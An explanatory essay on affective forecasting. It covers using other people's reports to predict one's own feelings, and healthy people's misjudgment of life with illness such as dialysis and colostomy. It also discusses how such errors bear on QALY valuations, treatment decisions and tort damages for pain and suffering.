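Surrogation, or predicting your own reaction from other people's reports, works best when people react alike. Suppose a man's own forecasts are 15 points too high on average, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of 10. His mean squared error is 15² + 10² = 325. He could instead use the average report of many other people, which we assume is neither too high nor too low for people in general. If individual reactions vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20, the mean squared error is 20² = 400, so his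 own forecasts are more accurate. If the standard deviation is 15, the error falls to 225 and the average report is more accurate. The two methods are equally accurate when the standard deviation of individual reactions is √325, or about 18 points.

It also matters how many people he asks. A single stranger may be unusual too, so her difference from the average adds to his. If individual reactions have a standard deviation of s, the average report of n randomly chosen people scores

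s² × (1 + 1/n)

When s is 15, one stranger's report scores 450, two reports score 337.5 and three score 300, so he needs at least three to do better than his own forecast. Ten score 247.5, and adding more improves the score very little. In the speed-dating experiment, one stranger's rating was enough, which suggests that the women reacted fairly similarly to the same man or that the profiles were a very poor guide.

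Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, developed a model of when other people's opinions help predict what a person will like. The benefit depends on how varied the group's tastes are, how similar they are to the person's own, and how finely the person distinguishes between good and bad examples. IESE Insight's *Taste Test* describes two studies supporting the model. In one, 108 people rated pieces of music. In the other, people watched clips from short films, predicted how much they would enjoy the whole films, and rated the films after watching them a week later. Simple averages of other participants' judgments helped to predict what a given person liked, and 10 to 15 opinions could be enough if the group had a good mix of similar and different tastes. Any outside opinion can help someone who knows little about the thing in question,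 but someone who knows it well does better to ask people with similar tastes.

These calculations assume that the reports are unbiased. Walsh and Ayton suggest telling job applicants how happy a company's employees are, but the employees' average would leave out everyone who was unhappy enough to resign. If that made the average 12 points too high for a typical applicant, a report that would otherwise score 225 would score 12² + 15² = 369, worse than the man's own forecast.

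He doesn't have to choose between the two sources, either. If he gives the report of many people a weight of w and his own forecast the rest, and their errors are independent, the combination scores

(1 − w)² × 325 + w² × 225

This score is lowest at a w of about 0.59, where it is 133, well below the score of either source alone. The real gain from combining them would be smaller, because something unexpected on the day makes both sources wrong in the same direction. Still, it was reasonable for Walsh and Ayton's participants to use both the description and the report, though they may have given the report too little weight.

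A more accurate source can still lead to worse choices. Suppose the man must choose between two holidays that really differ by 10 points. His 15-point bias affects both forecasts equally, so it doesn't change which holiday he ranks higher. Only the remaining errors can do that, and their standard deviation is 10 for his own forecasts and 15 for the reports. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, he picks the better holiday 76 per cent of the time using his own forecasts and 68 per cent using the reports, even though the reports have the lower mean squared error. The reports are more useful when he is deciding whether to travel at all, because his bias then affects the decision.

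### Observers and other viewpoints

Besides reporting their own feelings as surrogates, other people can predict how someone else will feel. PsyBlog's *The Impressive Power of a Stranger's Advice* describes an experiment by McConnell and colleagues in which observers who watched participants' faces predicted the participants' pleasure better than the participants did. The observers apparently saw reactions that the participants overlooked in themselves.

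Observers can also be too optimistic about another person's future. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In these markets, 1,660 users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would go to the gym three times that week. The price of a bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. Users achieved the outcome 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, while outside events happened 0.9 points less often. The overestimate appeared within a day of trading, even in markets where the user never traded. Observers did not overestimate the probability of outcomes the user would not want, such as falling ill.

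These bets concerned behaviour, not feelings, but they show that many outsiders with an incentive to be right can still be too hopeful about someone. They also show that correcting an average bias may help little. A bias of 0.044 adds only about 0.002 to the mean squared error, compared with a total error of 0.25 for always predicting 50 per cent. When Chen and colleagues used earlier markets to correct later forecasts, accuracy improved by just 1.5 per cent. The main problem was that prices did not distinguish successes from failures well, and much of the information needed to tell them apart came from the people being bet on.

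Another suggestion is to imagine the event happening to somebody else, but this did not help with kidney disease. Walsh and Ayton's participants predicted a happiness of 3.09 for someone close to them. In a separate study, similar participants predicted 3.83 for themselves, which was closer to the patients' 6.5.

Barkan (2024), in *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, used gambles to compare deciding for oneself with deciding for a close friend. Before a first bet, students planned whether they would accept a second if they won and if they lost, then decided again once they knew the result. When betting for themselves, they became more cautious than planned after a win and bolder after a loss. When deciding for a friend, they did the opposite. Changing the viewpoint reversed the error but did not remove it. But Barkan measured willingness to gamble and did not test whether taking a friend's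 viewpoint improves people's forecasts for themselves.

### Exercises that change how people imagine an event

Thinking about other activities makes people's forecasts milder, as it did when football fans filled in diaries, but there is only weak evidence that it makes them more accurate. Walsh and Ayton also describe research on health conditions in which such exercises had little effect, while exercises that drew people's attention to how they adapt reduced the bias. One kind of exercise may work where the other fails because they address different mistakes.

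Self-affirmation, or expressing a value that is important to you, is supposed to work by strengthening the defences that people neglect when they forecast. In *Self-affirmation and affective forecasting*, Pauketat, Moons and colleagues (2016) asked 61 students to rank five kinds of values, such as religious and political ones. Half then had the chance to agree with statements expressing their most important value, and the other half with statements expressing their least important. All the students imagined receiving either an unexpected $300 bill or an unexpected $600 refund from their university, and predicted how they would feel immediately afterwards, from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive).

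Students who had affirmed their top value predicted they would feel better after the bill than the others did, with ratings of 5.44 and 2.87. The two groups' forecasts for the refund hardly differed, at 8.12 and 8.21. Students who had affirmed their value also found the bill less disturbing, but were not in a better mood. A second experiment, in which students wrote an essay about a value, had a similar result.

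Pauketat and colleagues' first experiment shows that self-affirmation made forecasts milder, but not that it corrected forecasting errors, as the grant summary on Grantome claims, because nobody in the experiment received a bill. The forecasts may even have become too mild. The middle of the scale is 5, so affirmed students expected to feel slightly more good than bad just after learning that they owed $300. People also tend to predict their immediate reactions fairly accurately, so there may have been little error to correct.

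There is less evidence that general training helps. National Geographic reports that attempts to train people to imagine the future more accurately have largely failed, and the Grantome summary describes methods that failed or worked only in limited circumstances. Sun, Duan and Chen (2020) are more optimistic in *Causes and Interventions of Affective Forecasting Bias*, where they conclude from a decade of research that the bias can be reduced. These sources may disagree partly over whether a milder forecast counts as an improvement. The jellybean experiment suggests that recording one's forecasts may be a more promising form of practice.

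### Whether people choose differently

None of these experiments shows that a method for improving forecasts led people to make more satisfying choices. The speed daters did not choose whom to meet, and the students who imagined kidney disease had no treatment to accept or refuse. *Receiving advice on matters of taste* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2011) reports four studies in which people chose music using recommendations and were strongly drawn to recommenders whose choices resembled their own. The more finely people distinguished between pieces of music, the more they sought a similar adviser instead of following the majority. These studies show that people will act on others' opinions, but not that surrogation corrected a mistaken forecast.

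*Interventions to Engage Affective Forecasting in Health-Related Decision Making* (2018) combined experiments that tried to improve patients' health choices by addressing how they expected to feel. A healthier choice does not prove that the forecast behind it was more accurate. For example, a message that makes people exaggerate how much they would regret missing a vaccination might persuade more of them to get it, even though it makes their forecasts less accurate.

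A direct test of whether other people's reports help would use a choice that people are about to make anyway, such as which flat to rent. Researchers could give everyone the usual descriptions and give a randomly selected half reports from previous tenants as well, including those who moved out early. They would then record each person's forecasts, choice of flat and satisfaction a year later. If the reports changed the forecasts but not the choices, people may have been choosing for reasons other than expected happiness. If the reports changed the choices but left people no more satisfied, the previous tenants' tastes may have been too different from their own.

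## Predicting life with illness or disability

Healthy people usually expect a chronic illness or disability to make them much less happy than patients say they are. The students who imagined a year with kidney disease made this error, and people make it about other conditions too. In a survey by Walsh and Ayton, described in a 2022 Happier Lives Institute report, healthy people rated their own happiness at 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 9. They predicted 3.9 for people with a condition such as diabetes, asthma or epilepsy, but people with these conditions reported 5.9.

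This gap does not prove that healthy people's predictions are wrong. Patients may exaggerate their happiness to avoid seeming like complainers to the people who care for them, or they may remember their best moments and forget long stretches of mild misery. Researchers can reduce both problems by asking patients about their moods as they go about their day.

### Moods on dialysis

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, studied 49 people whose kidneys had failed and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. A machine filtered the patients' blood three times a week, for about three hours each time. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments, and they rated how they had felt just before each beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). After the week, they estimated how they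 would feel in other circumstances.

| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Rated in the moment | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimated for a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagined on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The two groups' actual moods did not differ significantly. Given the size of the study, the patients' true average could be about 0.3 points below that of healthy people, but healthy people expected dialysis to put them 1.05 points below their typical week. They even expected their average mood on dialysis to be unpleasant, which is an unusual mistake because people normally predict correctly whether a feeling will be good or bad. Patients made the opposite error, thinking they would have been much happier if they had never been ill, and happier than the healthy people actually were.

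Only 35 per cent of the patients the researchers approached agreed to take part. Those who declined reported a similar average mood on a short questionnaire, although some said they were too tired to fill it in. The patients had also been on dialysis for more than three years on average, so the study provides little evidence about the first weeks of treatment.

Even when patients' average mood is good, they can have bad hours, and some may be very unhappy. *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue* sampled the moods of 156 patients over a week, and many reported worse mood and fatigue after dialysis sessions. *Prevalence and related factors of depressive symptoms in hemodialysis patients* classified 66 of 227 patients in northern China as having low mood. Someone deciding about dialysis should know about these risks as well as the average.

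### How far people recover

The best-known evidence that people adapt to disability is much weaker than its reputation suggests. *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) compared 22 winners of large lottery prizes, 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The lottery winners were no happier than the people who had not won. *Adaptation to disability*, an article on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, gives the popular version of the study, in which both the winners and the accident victims returned to their earlier level of happiness.

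The study could not have shown that the accident victims returned to their earlier level of happiness, because nobody had measured it before their accidents. They were also less happy than the people who had not won the lottery. According to the World Database of Happiness, all the victims were full-time patients at one rehabilitation institute. The result for the lottery winners is also uncertain. According to the same database, 48 per cent of the winners the researchers approached did not take part. With 22 people in each group, a study would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three.

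The psychologist Richard Lucas compared people's satisfaction before and after they became disabled, using two large surveys that question the same people every year. He had an average of seven years of data on either side of the disability. A review quoted in Bet On It's *Bumps on the Treadmill* reports that satisfaction fell moderately or sharply and showed very little sign of recovery. People certified as fully disabled were 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier level.

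Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, found more recovery, roughly 30 to 50 per cent depending on how severe the disability was. If a disability at first lowers well-being by 10 points, a loss of 5 to 7 points would remain. These results do not directly contradict the dialysis study, which concerned a different condition and measured mood instead of satisfaction. But they rule out the claim that people generally recover completely from disability. People could still overestimate the loss.

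### Whether patients use the scale differently

Someone whose life has become harder may call a day "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call the same day "slightly pleasant". If so, patients could give high ratings without feeling as good as healthy people do. Riis and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008), in *Are They Really That Happy?*, tested whether patients simply use higher numbers than healthy people when they rate quality of life. They surveyed 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. Everyone rated the quality of life in 25 circumstances, from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, on a scale from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). Both groups of patients rated and ranked their own disease higher than healthy people did, but did not rate the other disease higher. The average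 rating across all 25 items was about the same in every group. If patients simply used higher numbers, they would have raised all their ratings and left the order unchanged.

This is good evidence against a general shift in how patients use the scale, but it explains only a small part of the gap for lung disease. The published statistics imply that patients rated a description of lung disease only about 3 points higher than healthy people did, or about 58 against 54, yet patients rated their own lives at 73. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from a difference in what people are rating. The description covers only the illness, while a patient's life may also include a good marriage and a job she likes.

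The same study shows that illness does make life worse. The table compares two measures of the loss. The first is the drop that healthy people implied when they rated their own lives and then life with the disease. The second is the difference between healthy people's ratings of their own lives and the ratings given by patients whose condition resembled the description.

| Disease | Loss implied by healthy people | Reported difference |
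|---|---|---|
| Lung disease | 28.3 | 10.4 |
| Diabetes | 19.1 | 6.8 |

Healthy people were right that these diseases go with a lower quality of life, but they exaggerated the difference nearly threefold.

### Whether the two groups picture different conditions

A healthy person who reads about lung disease may picture someone gasping in a hospital bed, while a patient may think of getting out of breath on the stairs. In *It must be awful for them*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006) gave some participants a description of either a mild case, with breathlessness only after extreme exertion, or a severe one, with breathlessness even at rest. Healthy people rated the mild case at 54.9, about 15 points below the patients' rating of 70.3. The two groups' ratings of the severe case were much closer, at 39.1 and 41.6.

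Other participants saw five levels of severity together. Their ratings of the mildest and most severe cases differed by 45 points among healthy people and 67 among patients. Among participants who saw only one level, the differences were 16 points for healthy people and 29 for patients. People therefore need to know where a case falls in the range of a disease to rate it meaningfully.

The description that healthy people read in the dialysis study seems to have been fair. When the patients imagined being the person it described, they predicted a mood of 0.63, almost the same as their estimate for their own typical week. A poor description therefore does not explain why healthy people expected to feel much worse.

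### Whether patients have lowered their aims

Patients may also be content because they have stopped wanting things they can no longer have. Suppose a climber loses the use of her legs, takes up music and comes to care about it as much as she once cared about climbing. Another climber with the same disability finds nothing to replace climbing and learns to expect little from life. Both may report the same good mood, but many people would say the second has lost more than his reported mood suggests.

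None of the tests above can separate these cases, because both climbers may sincerely feel fine and use the scale as they always did. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that adapting involves judgment, coping and a person's surroundings as well as the fading of sensations. On that view, researchers would need to ask what patients now do and value, and whether they endorse the change. Riis and colleagues also accept that people may fear illness for its effects on meaning, achievement or identity, even if it doesn't change their mood.

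### Attempts to change healthy people's predictions

If focalism causes the error, thinking about the rest of life should raise healthy people's ratings of life with a disability. In *Do Nonpatients Underestimate the Quality of Life Associated with Chronic Health Conditions*, Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (2001) asked members of the public to consider how paraplegia, an amputation below the knee or partial blindness would affect many areas of life. Across three experiments with ten versions of the questionnaire, ratings rose significantly in only one case, and the increase was small.

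This counts against the focusing illusion as the main cause, though the exercise may have been a weak remedy. It had people consider how the disability would affect each area of life, which kept their attention on the disability. The diary in the football study, by contrast, listed ordinary activities and did not mention the game. In another experiment, people who first considered their own ability to adapt to bad events, including paraplegia, then placed a higher value on saving the lives of people with paraplegia relative to saving healthy people. This suggests that overlooking adaptation contributes to the error.

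Such exercises could backfire for some conditions. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) suspected that healthy people underestimate pain because it has no clear outward sign. They found that people in pain gave the condition a lower value than pain-free people did. If a healthy person's forecast about chronic pain is already too cheerful, telling them that patients adapt would make it less accurate.

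### Permanent and reversible colostomies

A colostomy brings the large intestine out through an opening in the abdomen, so waste collects in a bag. An ileostomy does the same with the small intestine. Surgeons can later reverse some of these operations, depending mostly on the patient's anatomy. People with the same disability therefore have different prospects. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) used this difference to test whether hope of a cure interferes with adaptation. They surveyed 30 patients with permanent openings and 41 with reversible ones.

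| Measure | Type | One week after leaving hospital | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1 to 7) | Permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction (1 to 7) | Reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Quality of life (0 to 10) | Permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Quality of life (0 to 10) | Reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

Patients with permanent openings improved significantly on both measures, while the others did not improve on either. This resembles the experiments in which people came to like a print or poster more when they could not exchange it. People who expect their old life back may see little reason to get used to the new one, or may keep comparing the two.

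However, only 33 people gave ratings at both the start and the end, 14 of them with reversible openings. Thirteen patients had their operation reversed before the last survey, and the researchers left out their later ratings. Those still waiting may have had complications or delays, which would make them less satisfied regardless of any effect of hope.

Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *After Adversity Strikes*, seem to have studied largely the same patients but found no significant difference between the two types. Their measure also covered how often patients felt calm, energetic or depressed. Waiting for a reversal may lower people's opinion of their life as a whole without affecting their daily mood, or the original result may have been due to chance. In *Experiences and coping with the altered body image in digestive stoma patients*, people with temporary openings said expecting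 a reversal helped them cope. They may be right, but they could not know how they would have felt without that hope.

Peeters and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people who have just become ill predict their recovery better than healthy people do. About six weeks after an amputation, 32 patients rated their well-being at 56.2 out of 100 and predicted 63.4 for three months later, but they then reported 56.1. Patients with a new colostomy expected a rise of about ten points within a month but gained about four. Their physical abilities had improved roughly as much as they expected, so they had probably overestimated how much this would improve their well-being.

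People waiting for a kidney transplant made a similar mistake in a study described by the Happier Lives Institute. They expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100 within a year, but it rose by 15. Healthy people seem to exaggerate how much worse illness will make them feel, and patients seem to exaggerate how much better they will feel when their health improves.

### What a year of illness is worth

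Health agencies with limited budgets have to compare treatments for very different conditions, so they put a number on the quality of life in each one. One way to get this number is the time trade-off, which asks how many healthy years would be as good as a longer period with the condition:

value = healthy years / years with the condition

If someone judges ten years with an illness to be as good as six healthy years, the illness has a value of 6/10 = 0.6 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). Multiplying this value by the number of years gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs.

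A cure adds 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 QALYs for every year the person would otherwise have been ill. If patients give their condition a value of 0.8, the cure adds only 0.2 a year, so using the patients' value halves its measured benefit. The effect is different for a treatment such as dialysis, which keeps people alive without curing them. The table shows the QALYs gained over 20 years.

| Treatment | Public value (0.6) | Patient value (0.8) |
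|---|---|---|
| Cures someone who would have lived 20 years with the condition | 8 | 4 |
| Gives someone 20 more years of life with the condition | 12 | 16 |

The values patients give to life with their condition therefore strengthen the case for prolonging their lives but make a cure harder to justify. A patient group that wants both would do best with high values when seeking life-prolonging treatment and low values when seeking a cure.

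The case for using patients' values is that patients know what the condition is like. Riis and colleagues warn that governments that rely on mistaken forecasts may fund programmes that hardly affect well-being and neglect others that would prevent misery. If the public overestimates the harm of conditions that people adapt to and underestimates the harm of pain, using its values will move money away from people in pain.

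One argument for using the public's values is that the public pays for the service and has to set priorities before anyone knows who will fall ill. Patients' values may also hide real losses. If people with a disability have lowered their aims because nobody helped them, a high value would reflect their resignation but be treated as a reason to keep withholding help. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, treat this problem as part of the wider question of whether policy should follow what people choose or what they experience.

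Agencies can use both groups. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, prefers patients to describe their own health on a standard questionnaire, and then applies values from the general public. Healthy people therefore don't have to guess what the symptoms are, but they still have to imagine living with them.

A patient's answer to a time trade-off also contains a forecast, because she has to imagine the healthy life she is comparing with her own. The dialysis patients overestimated how happy they would be without kidney disease. Patients like them may offer to give up too many years for a cure, at least if they want it only to feel happier. The values they assign to life with their illness would then be too low, though still higher than the public's.

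People who have recovered from a condition may misjudge what living with it was like, even though they have experienced it. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 colostomy patients, including 100 whose operation had been reversed, and 567 members of the public. In a time trade-off, the former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about the same as the public did. The researchers suggest that former patients rely on a theory of how bad it must have been rather than on an accurate memory.

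Another possible reason is that the former patients, who all had reversible colostomies, really were less satisfied while they had them. If so, they could be remembering correctly, and their answers would be little guide to life with a permanent colostomy. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after the reversal.

### Decisions about treatment

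The same errors can affect a patient's own choices. Suppose a woman with a painful bowel disease rates her life at 5 out of 10. She expects it to fall to 3 if she has her colon removed, so she refuses the operation. If life afterwards would really be a 6, her forecast leaves her one point worse off for as long as the disease continues. *Perceived and Actual Quality of Life With Ulcerative Colitis* (2011) notes that patients with this disease often refuse surgery, despite evidence that it might improve their quality of life. But a patient can refuse surgery without making a forecasting error, because an operation carries risks and some people would accept more pain to keep their body intact.

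Forecasts also matter for an advance directive, a document that states which treatments a person would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide. A healthy man might write that he would never want dialysis because he expects it to make him miserable. The evidence suggests he is probably too pessimistic, but that doesn't necessarily make his directive wrong, since he may care more about independence or sparing his family than about his mood.

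The evidence also leaves out many of the patients to whom directives apply. Riis and colleagues excluded people with dementia, and everyone in their study could understand and answer questions. A directive usually takes effect when someone has lost that ability, and we cannot assume that a person with severe brain damage would adapt as these patients did. It would help if people recorded their reasons when writing a directive. If a man refuses dialysis because he expects to be unhappy, his family and doctors could check that forecast against what patients report. If he refuses it in the event that he can no longer recognise his children, his choice does not depend on a forecast of happiness. He could also review the directive after a diagnosis, when he knows more about the condition, although fear or pain could then distort his choice.

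People deciding whether to take a medical test must predict how they would cope with a bad result. The Happier Lives Institute cites a study of HIV tests by Sieff, Dawes and Loewenstein as evidence that people overestimate how strongly they will react. Someone who avoids an HIV test out of dread may miss effective treatment, so this error can do serious harm. Huntington's disease has no cure, so the decision to be tested for it depends more on how the person would feel. In the study that Wilson and Gilbert cite, people adapted well to bad results, but they had all chosen to be tested. People who refuse the test may know that they would take a bad result harder.

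Clinicians can give patients some of this evidence without telling them what to choose. Before an operation, a surgeon could describe how people feel a month and a year after it, including those who are unhappy, and introduce the patient to someone who has lived with the result. The patient also needs to know what she will be able to do and how much pain to expect. Reports from current patients leave out people who died or stopped treatment, so the surgeon should also mention what happened to those people.

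After the operation, patients may need different advice. The new amputees already expected more improvement than they got, so promising them that they would soon feel better could have added to their disappointment. Smith and colleagues question the habit of giving patients an optimistic prognosis that the doctor does not believe. A patient who knows that a reversal is unlikely can start getting used to the colostomy, while one who has been promised a reversal may put off adjusting for months. Smith and colleagues do not suggest that surgeons should choose permanent colostomies when reversible ones are possible.

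## Damages for pain and suffering

Someone injured through another person's negligence can sue for enough money to restore them, as far as money can, to their position before the injury. Part of the award covers economic losses such as wages and medical bills. Non-economic damages cover the rest, which are losses that have no market price. To set that amount, jurors may have to predict how a stranger will feel for decades, which is similar to the prediction healthy people got wrong about life on dialysis.

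Damages for pain and suffering cover physical pain and the distress it causes. "Hedonic damages" cover lost enjoyment of life, such as no longer being able to dance, garden or play with one's children. Some U.S. states treat hedonic damages as a separate award, while others let jurors include them in pain and suffering. Judges usually tell jurors that they may compensate for pain the plaintiff is reasonably certain to suffer in the future, but jurors get no formula for doing so. They have to forecast how the plaintiff will feel and decide how much money to award for it.

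### The argument for reform

In *Illusory Losses* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that juries are likely to overestimate how much injuries reduce happiness. Spelled out, the case for changing these awards runs as follows:

1. Non-economic damages should match the happiness a person loses.
2. People with permanent injuries regain much of their happiness.
3. Jurors do not foresee this.
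4. Awards for many permanent injuries are therefore too high.

To support the second step, Sunstein argues that injured people adapt to their injuries and spend most of their time thinking about other things. For the third, he reasons that people who mispredict their own feelings will probably mispredict a plaintiff's too. He proposes that experts draw up a schedule of damages to replace jurors' estimates.

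In *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability*, the law professors Bagenstos and Schlanger (2007) also think that jurors exaggerate the unhappiness of disabled people, but they do not want to reduce total awards. They would abolish damages for the enjoyment that a disability supposedly takes away. Courts would still compensate for physical pain, medical care, equipment, personal assistance and lost opportunities, and might award more for these than they do now.

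In *Tort Damages and the New Science of Happiness*, Swedloff and Huang (2010) reject both reforms. They accept that people forecast feelings badly, but they argue that adaptation is weaker than the reformers suppose and that courts compensate for more than unhappiness. They would keep juries and give them better guidance, such as expert evidence on how injured people feel.

### What jurors hear

A trial keeps jurors' attention on the injury, which encourages focalism, and the plaintiff's lawyers have reason to hide any recovery. Bagenstos and Schlanger quote a handbook's warning that plaintiffs may be poor witnesses to their own losses because they have learned to compensate for them. One lawyer complains that clients confined to a bed or wheelchair write "not bad today" in the diaries they keep as evidence. Some lawyers advise keeping the plaintiff out of the courtroom except to testify.

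In one Texas case, an escalator severed three toes of a four-year-old boy. The jury's $17 million award included $1 million for future pain and mental anguish and $6 million for physical impairment, which the trial judge cut to $1.8 million. An appeal court upheld both the $1 million and the $1.8 million, although it acknowledged that the boy was happy and played many sports. He had testified that he could do everything he used to do. The court gave more weight to evidence that running would become harder and that he would suffer when he could no longer keep up with his friends. (The parties later settled, and the judgment was vacated.)

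Bagenstos and Schlanger think the jurors and judges ignored the boy's recovery because they were sure a disability must make him unhappy. That is possible, but a child's happiness at the time of the trial does not establish how he will feel at 16. The jurors may also have wanted to compensate him for running less well, however he felt about it.

### Whether damages should match lost happiness

An accident at work might leave a woman with brain damage that makes her cheerful but unable to follow a conversation. If damages had to match lost happiness, she would get nothing for the brain damage. Ubel and Loewenstein (2008), in *Pain and Suffering Awards*, argue that awards for conditions such as paraplegia and blindness should be larger than lasting unhappiness alone would justify, because people reasonably care about more than their feelings.

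Courts already compensate for lost abilities. Swedloff and Huang describe a 1961 case in which Pennsylvania's highest court agreed that a jury had awarded too little to a man who was permanently disfigured and had lost his senses of taste and smell. They also point out that patients will give up a lot to be healthy. Colostomy patients who imagined having ten years left would give up an average of 19 months to live without the colostomy, and dialysis patients would give up more than half their remaining years for normal kidneys. But as with other time trade-offs, some of these patients may be offering years for happiness they would not gain.

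Compensating for lost abilities reduces the role of jurors' forecasts but does not eliminate it. A doctor can testify that a pianist will never play again, but jurors must still decide what that loss is worth. To do so, they will probably imagine being unable to play, and may overestimate how much they would mind.

The pianist is also the hardest case for Bagenstos and Schlanger, who admit that their rule would deny her compensation for losing a pleasure she may never replace. They reply that she would still receive money for her other losses, and that courts already leave some real harms uncompensated for policy reasons. For example, many states award nothing for grief over the death of a close friend.

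Bagenstos and Schlanger accept this drawback mainly because hedonic damages may harm disabled people. To win them, a plaintiff may have to tell a court that her injury has spoiled her life, and she may come to believe it. They compare her with people who claim disability benefits and, in proving that they cannot work, convince themselves of it. But this is only an analogy, and the research they cite finds that talking about trauma sometimes eases distress and sometimes prolongs it.

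Bagenstos and Schlanger also object to what some judges expect the money to buy. One judge awarded $400,000 to a boy with cerebral palsy and an intellectual disability, and suggested it could buy a big television or a birthday party with a magician. However happy the boy was, they would rather have seen the award pay for help with reading, job training and independent living.

### How much happiness an injury takes away

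Bagenstos and Schlanger wrote that people who become disabled typically suffer little or no permanent loss of enjoyment of life. Hiller reviewed the research in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* and concluded that this is probably untrue. The surveys that followed people before and after they became disabled also suggest that it is untrue.

Even people who recover completely have suffered in the meantime. Swedloff and Huang therefore propose adding up the loss over time:

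total loss = ∫ (happiness without the injury − happiness with it) dt

In an invented example, an injury lowers a woman's happiness by 40 points on a 100-point scale, and she has 40 years to live. One point lost for one year counts as one point-year.

| Course of her happiness | Point-years lost |
|---|---|
| No recovery, as jurors might expect | 1,600 |
| Half the loss disappears after two years | 840 |
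| All of it disappears after two years | 80 |

If she recovers halfway, jurors who expect no recovery overestimate her loss by 90 per cent, but the true loss is still large. An award based only on how she feels after a full recovery would be zero, which would leave her uncompensated for two bad years. It would also give companies too little reason to prevent such injuries.

The sum leaves out the effort of recovering. A woman may regain her old mood only after months of painful exercises and learning to dress with one hand. Swedloff and Huang would compensate her for that effort separately from the cost of therapy. They also note that severe injuries often cause people to lose their jobs, and that unemployment can lower satisfaction for years, even after people find new work.

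The distress from some conditions fades little. Sunstein makes an exception for injuries such as chronic pain, and the Happier Lives Institute names chronic pain and mental illness as the problems people are most likely to undervalue. Reducing all awards would therefore make some less accurate. Suppose jurors expect a man to lose 20 points of happiness a year from missing toes when he really loses 5, and to lose 5 from constant headaches when he really loses 15. If courts halved every award, the award for the toes would match a loss of 10 points, which is closer to the truth, but the award for the headaches would match a loss of 2.5 points, a sixth of the true loss.

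Forecasting research can show that jurors probably award too much for some injuries relative to others, but it cannot show on its own that awards are too high in dollars, because no market sets a price for a point on a happiness scale. If jurors exaggerated every loss by the same proportion, courts could correct the error by awarding fewer dollars per point.

### Whether jurors' forecasts determine awards

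Bagenstos and Schlanger inferred jurors' mistakes from court cases and from studies of people who were not serving on juries. Real jurors hear days of evidence and then discuss it. The defendant can call witnesses to show that the plaintiff has recovered, and judges tell jurors to consider how long the pain will last. Swedloff and Huang described it as an open question whether discussion reduces jurors' forecasting errors, increases them or has no effect.

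One defense of juries is that more severe injuries bring larger awards and that judges agree with most verdicts. This does not show that jurors forecast well, because judges may make the same mistakes. A mistaken forecast also does not prove that an award is mistaken, since jurors may be compensating for a lost ability or expressing anger at the defendant. To test whether forecasts affect awards, researchers could tell a random half of mock jurors how people with the injury usually feel, then compare the two groups' forecasts and awards. If only the forecasts differed, correcting them would do little to change damages.

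Sunstein's schedule would avoid the problem by using typical losses, but it would ignore differences between people with the same injury. Swedloff and Huang give the example of amputees, some of whom have constant pain that seems to come from the missing limb while others have none. A schedule could include separate entries for pain, but someone would still have to judge how bad each plaintiff's pain was.

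Many legislatures have limited non-economic damages, but not because of this research. California set a limit of $250,000 for medical malpractice cases in 1975, before psychologists had begun to study affective forecasting, and by 2010 another 23 states had followed. Supporters of these limits argued that juries were too generous. The limits apply whether or not an injury fades, so they can reduce an award for lifelong pain as much as one for a loss that people get used to. Sunstein's schedule and the abolition of hedonic damages for disability were still academic proposals when Swedloff and Huang criticised them in 2010.

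### Settling after a delay

In *Hedonic Adaptation and the Settlement of Civil Lawsuits*, Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur (2008) report that fewer than 2 per cent of federal civil cases go to trial, and that those which do take about two years from filing. They suggest that plaintiffs adapt during this time and become willing to settle for less.

In the standard economic model, a plaintiff will accept any offer above pD − c and the defendant will pay up to pD + c, where p is the plaintiff's chance of winning, D is the likely award and c is each side's trial costs. If the plaintiff has an even chance of winning $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000, both sides gain from any settlement between $40,000 and $60,000.

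This formula does not include adaptation. If jurors would still award $100,000, a plaintiff who cares only about money should demand the same amount however well she has recovered. Bronsteen and colleagues therefore rely on evidence that people also want a settlement to be fair. Suppose the plaintiff at first considers anything below $70,000 an insult. The defendant will pay no more than $60,000, so they cannot agree. Two years later she feels better and thinks $45,000 is fair, so they can settle for anything from $45,000 to $60,000.

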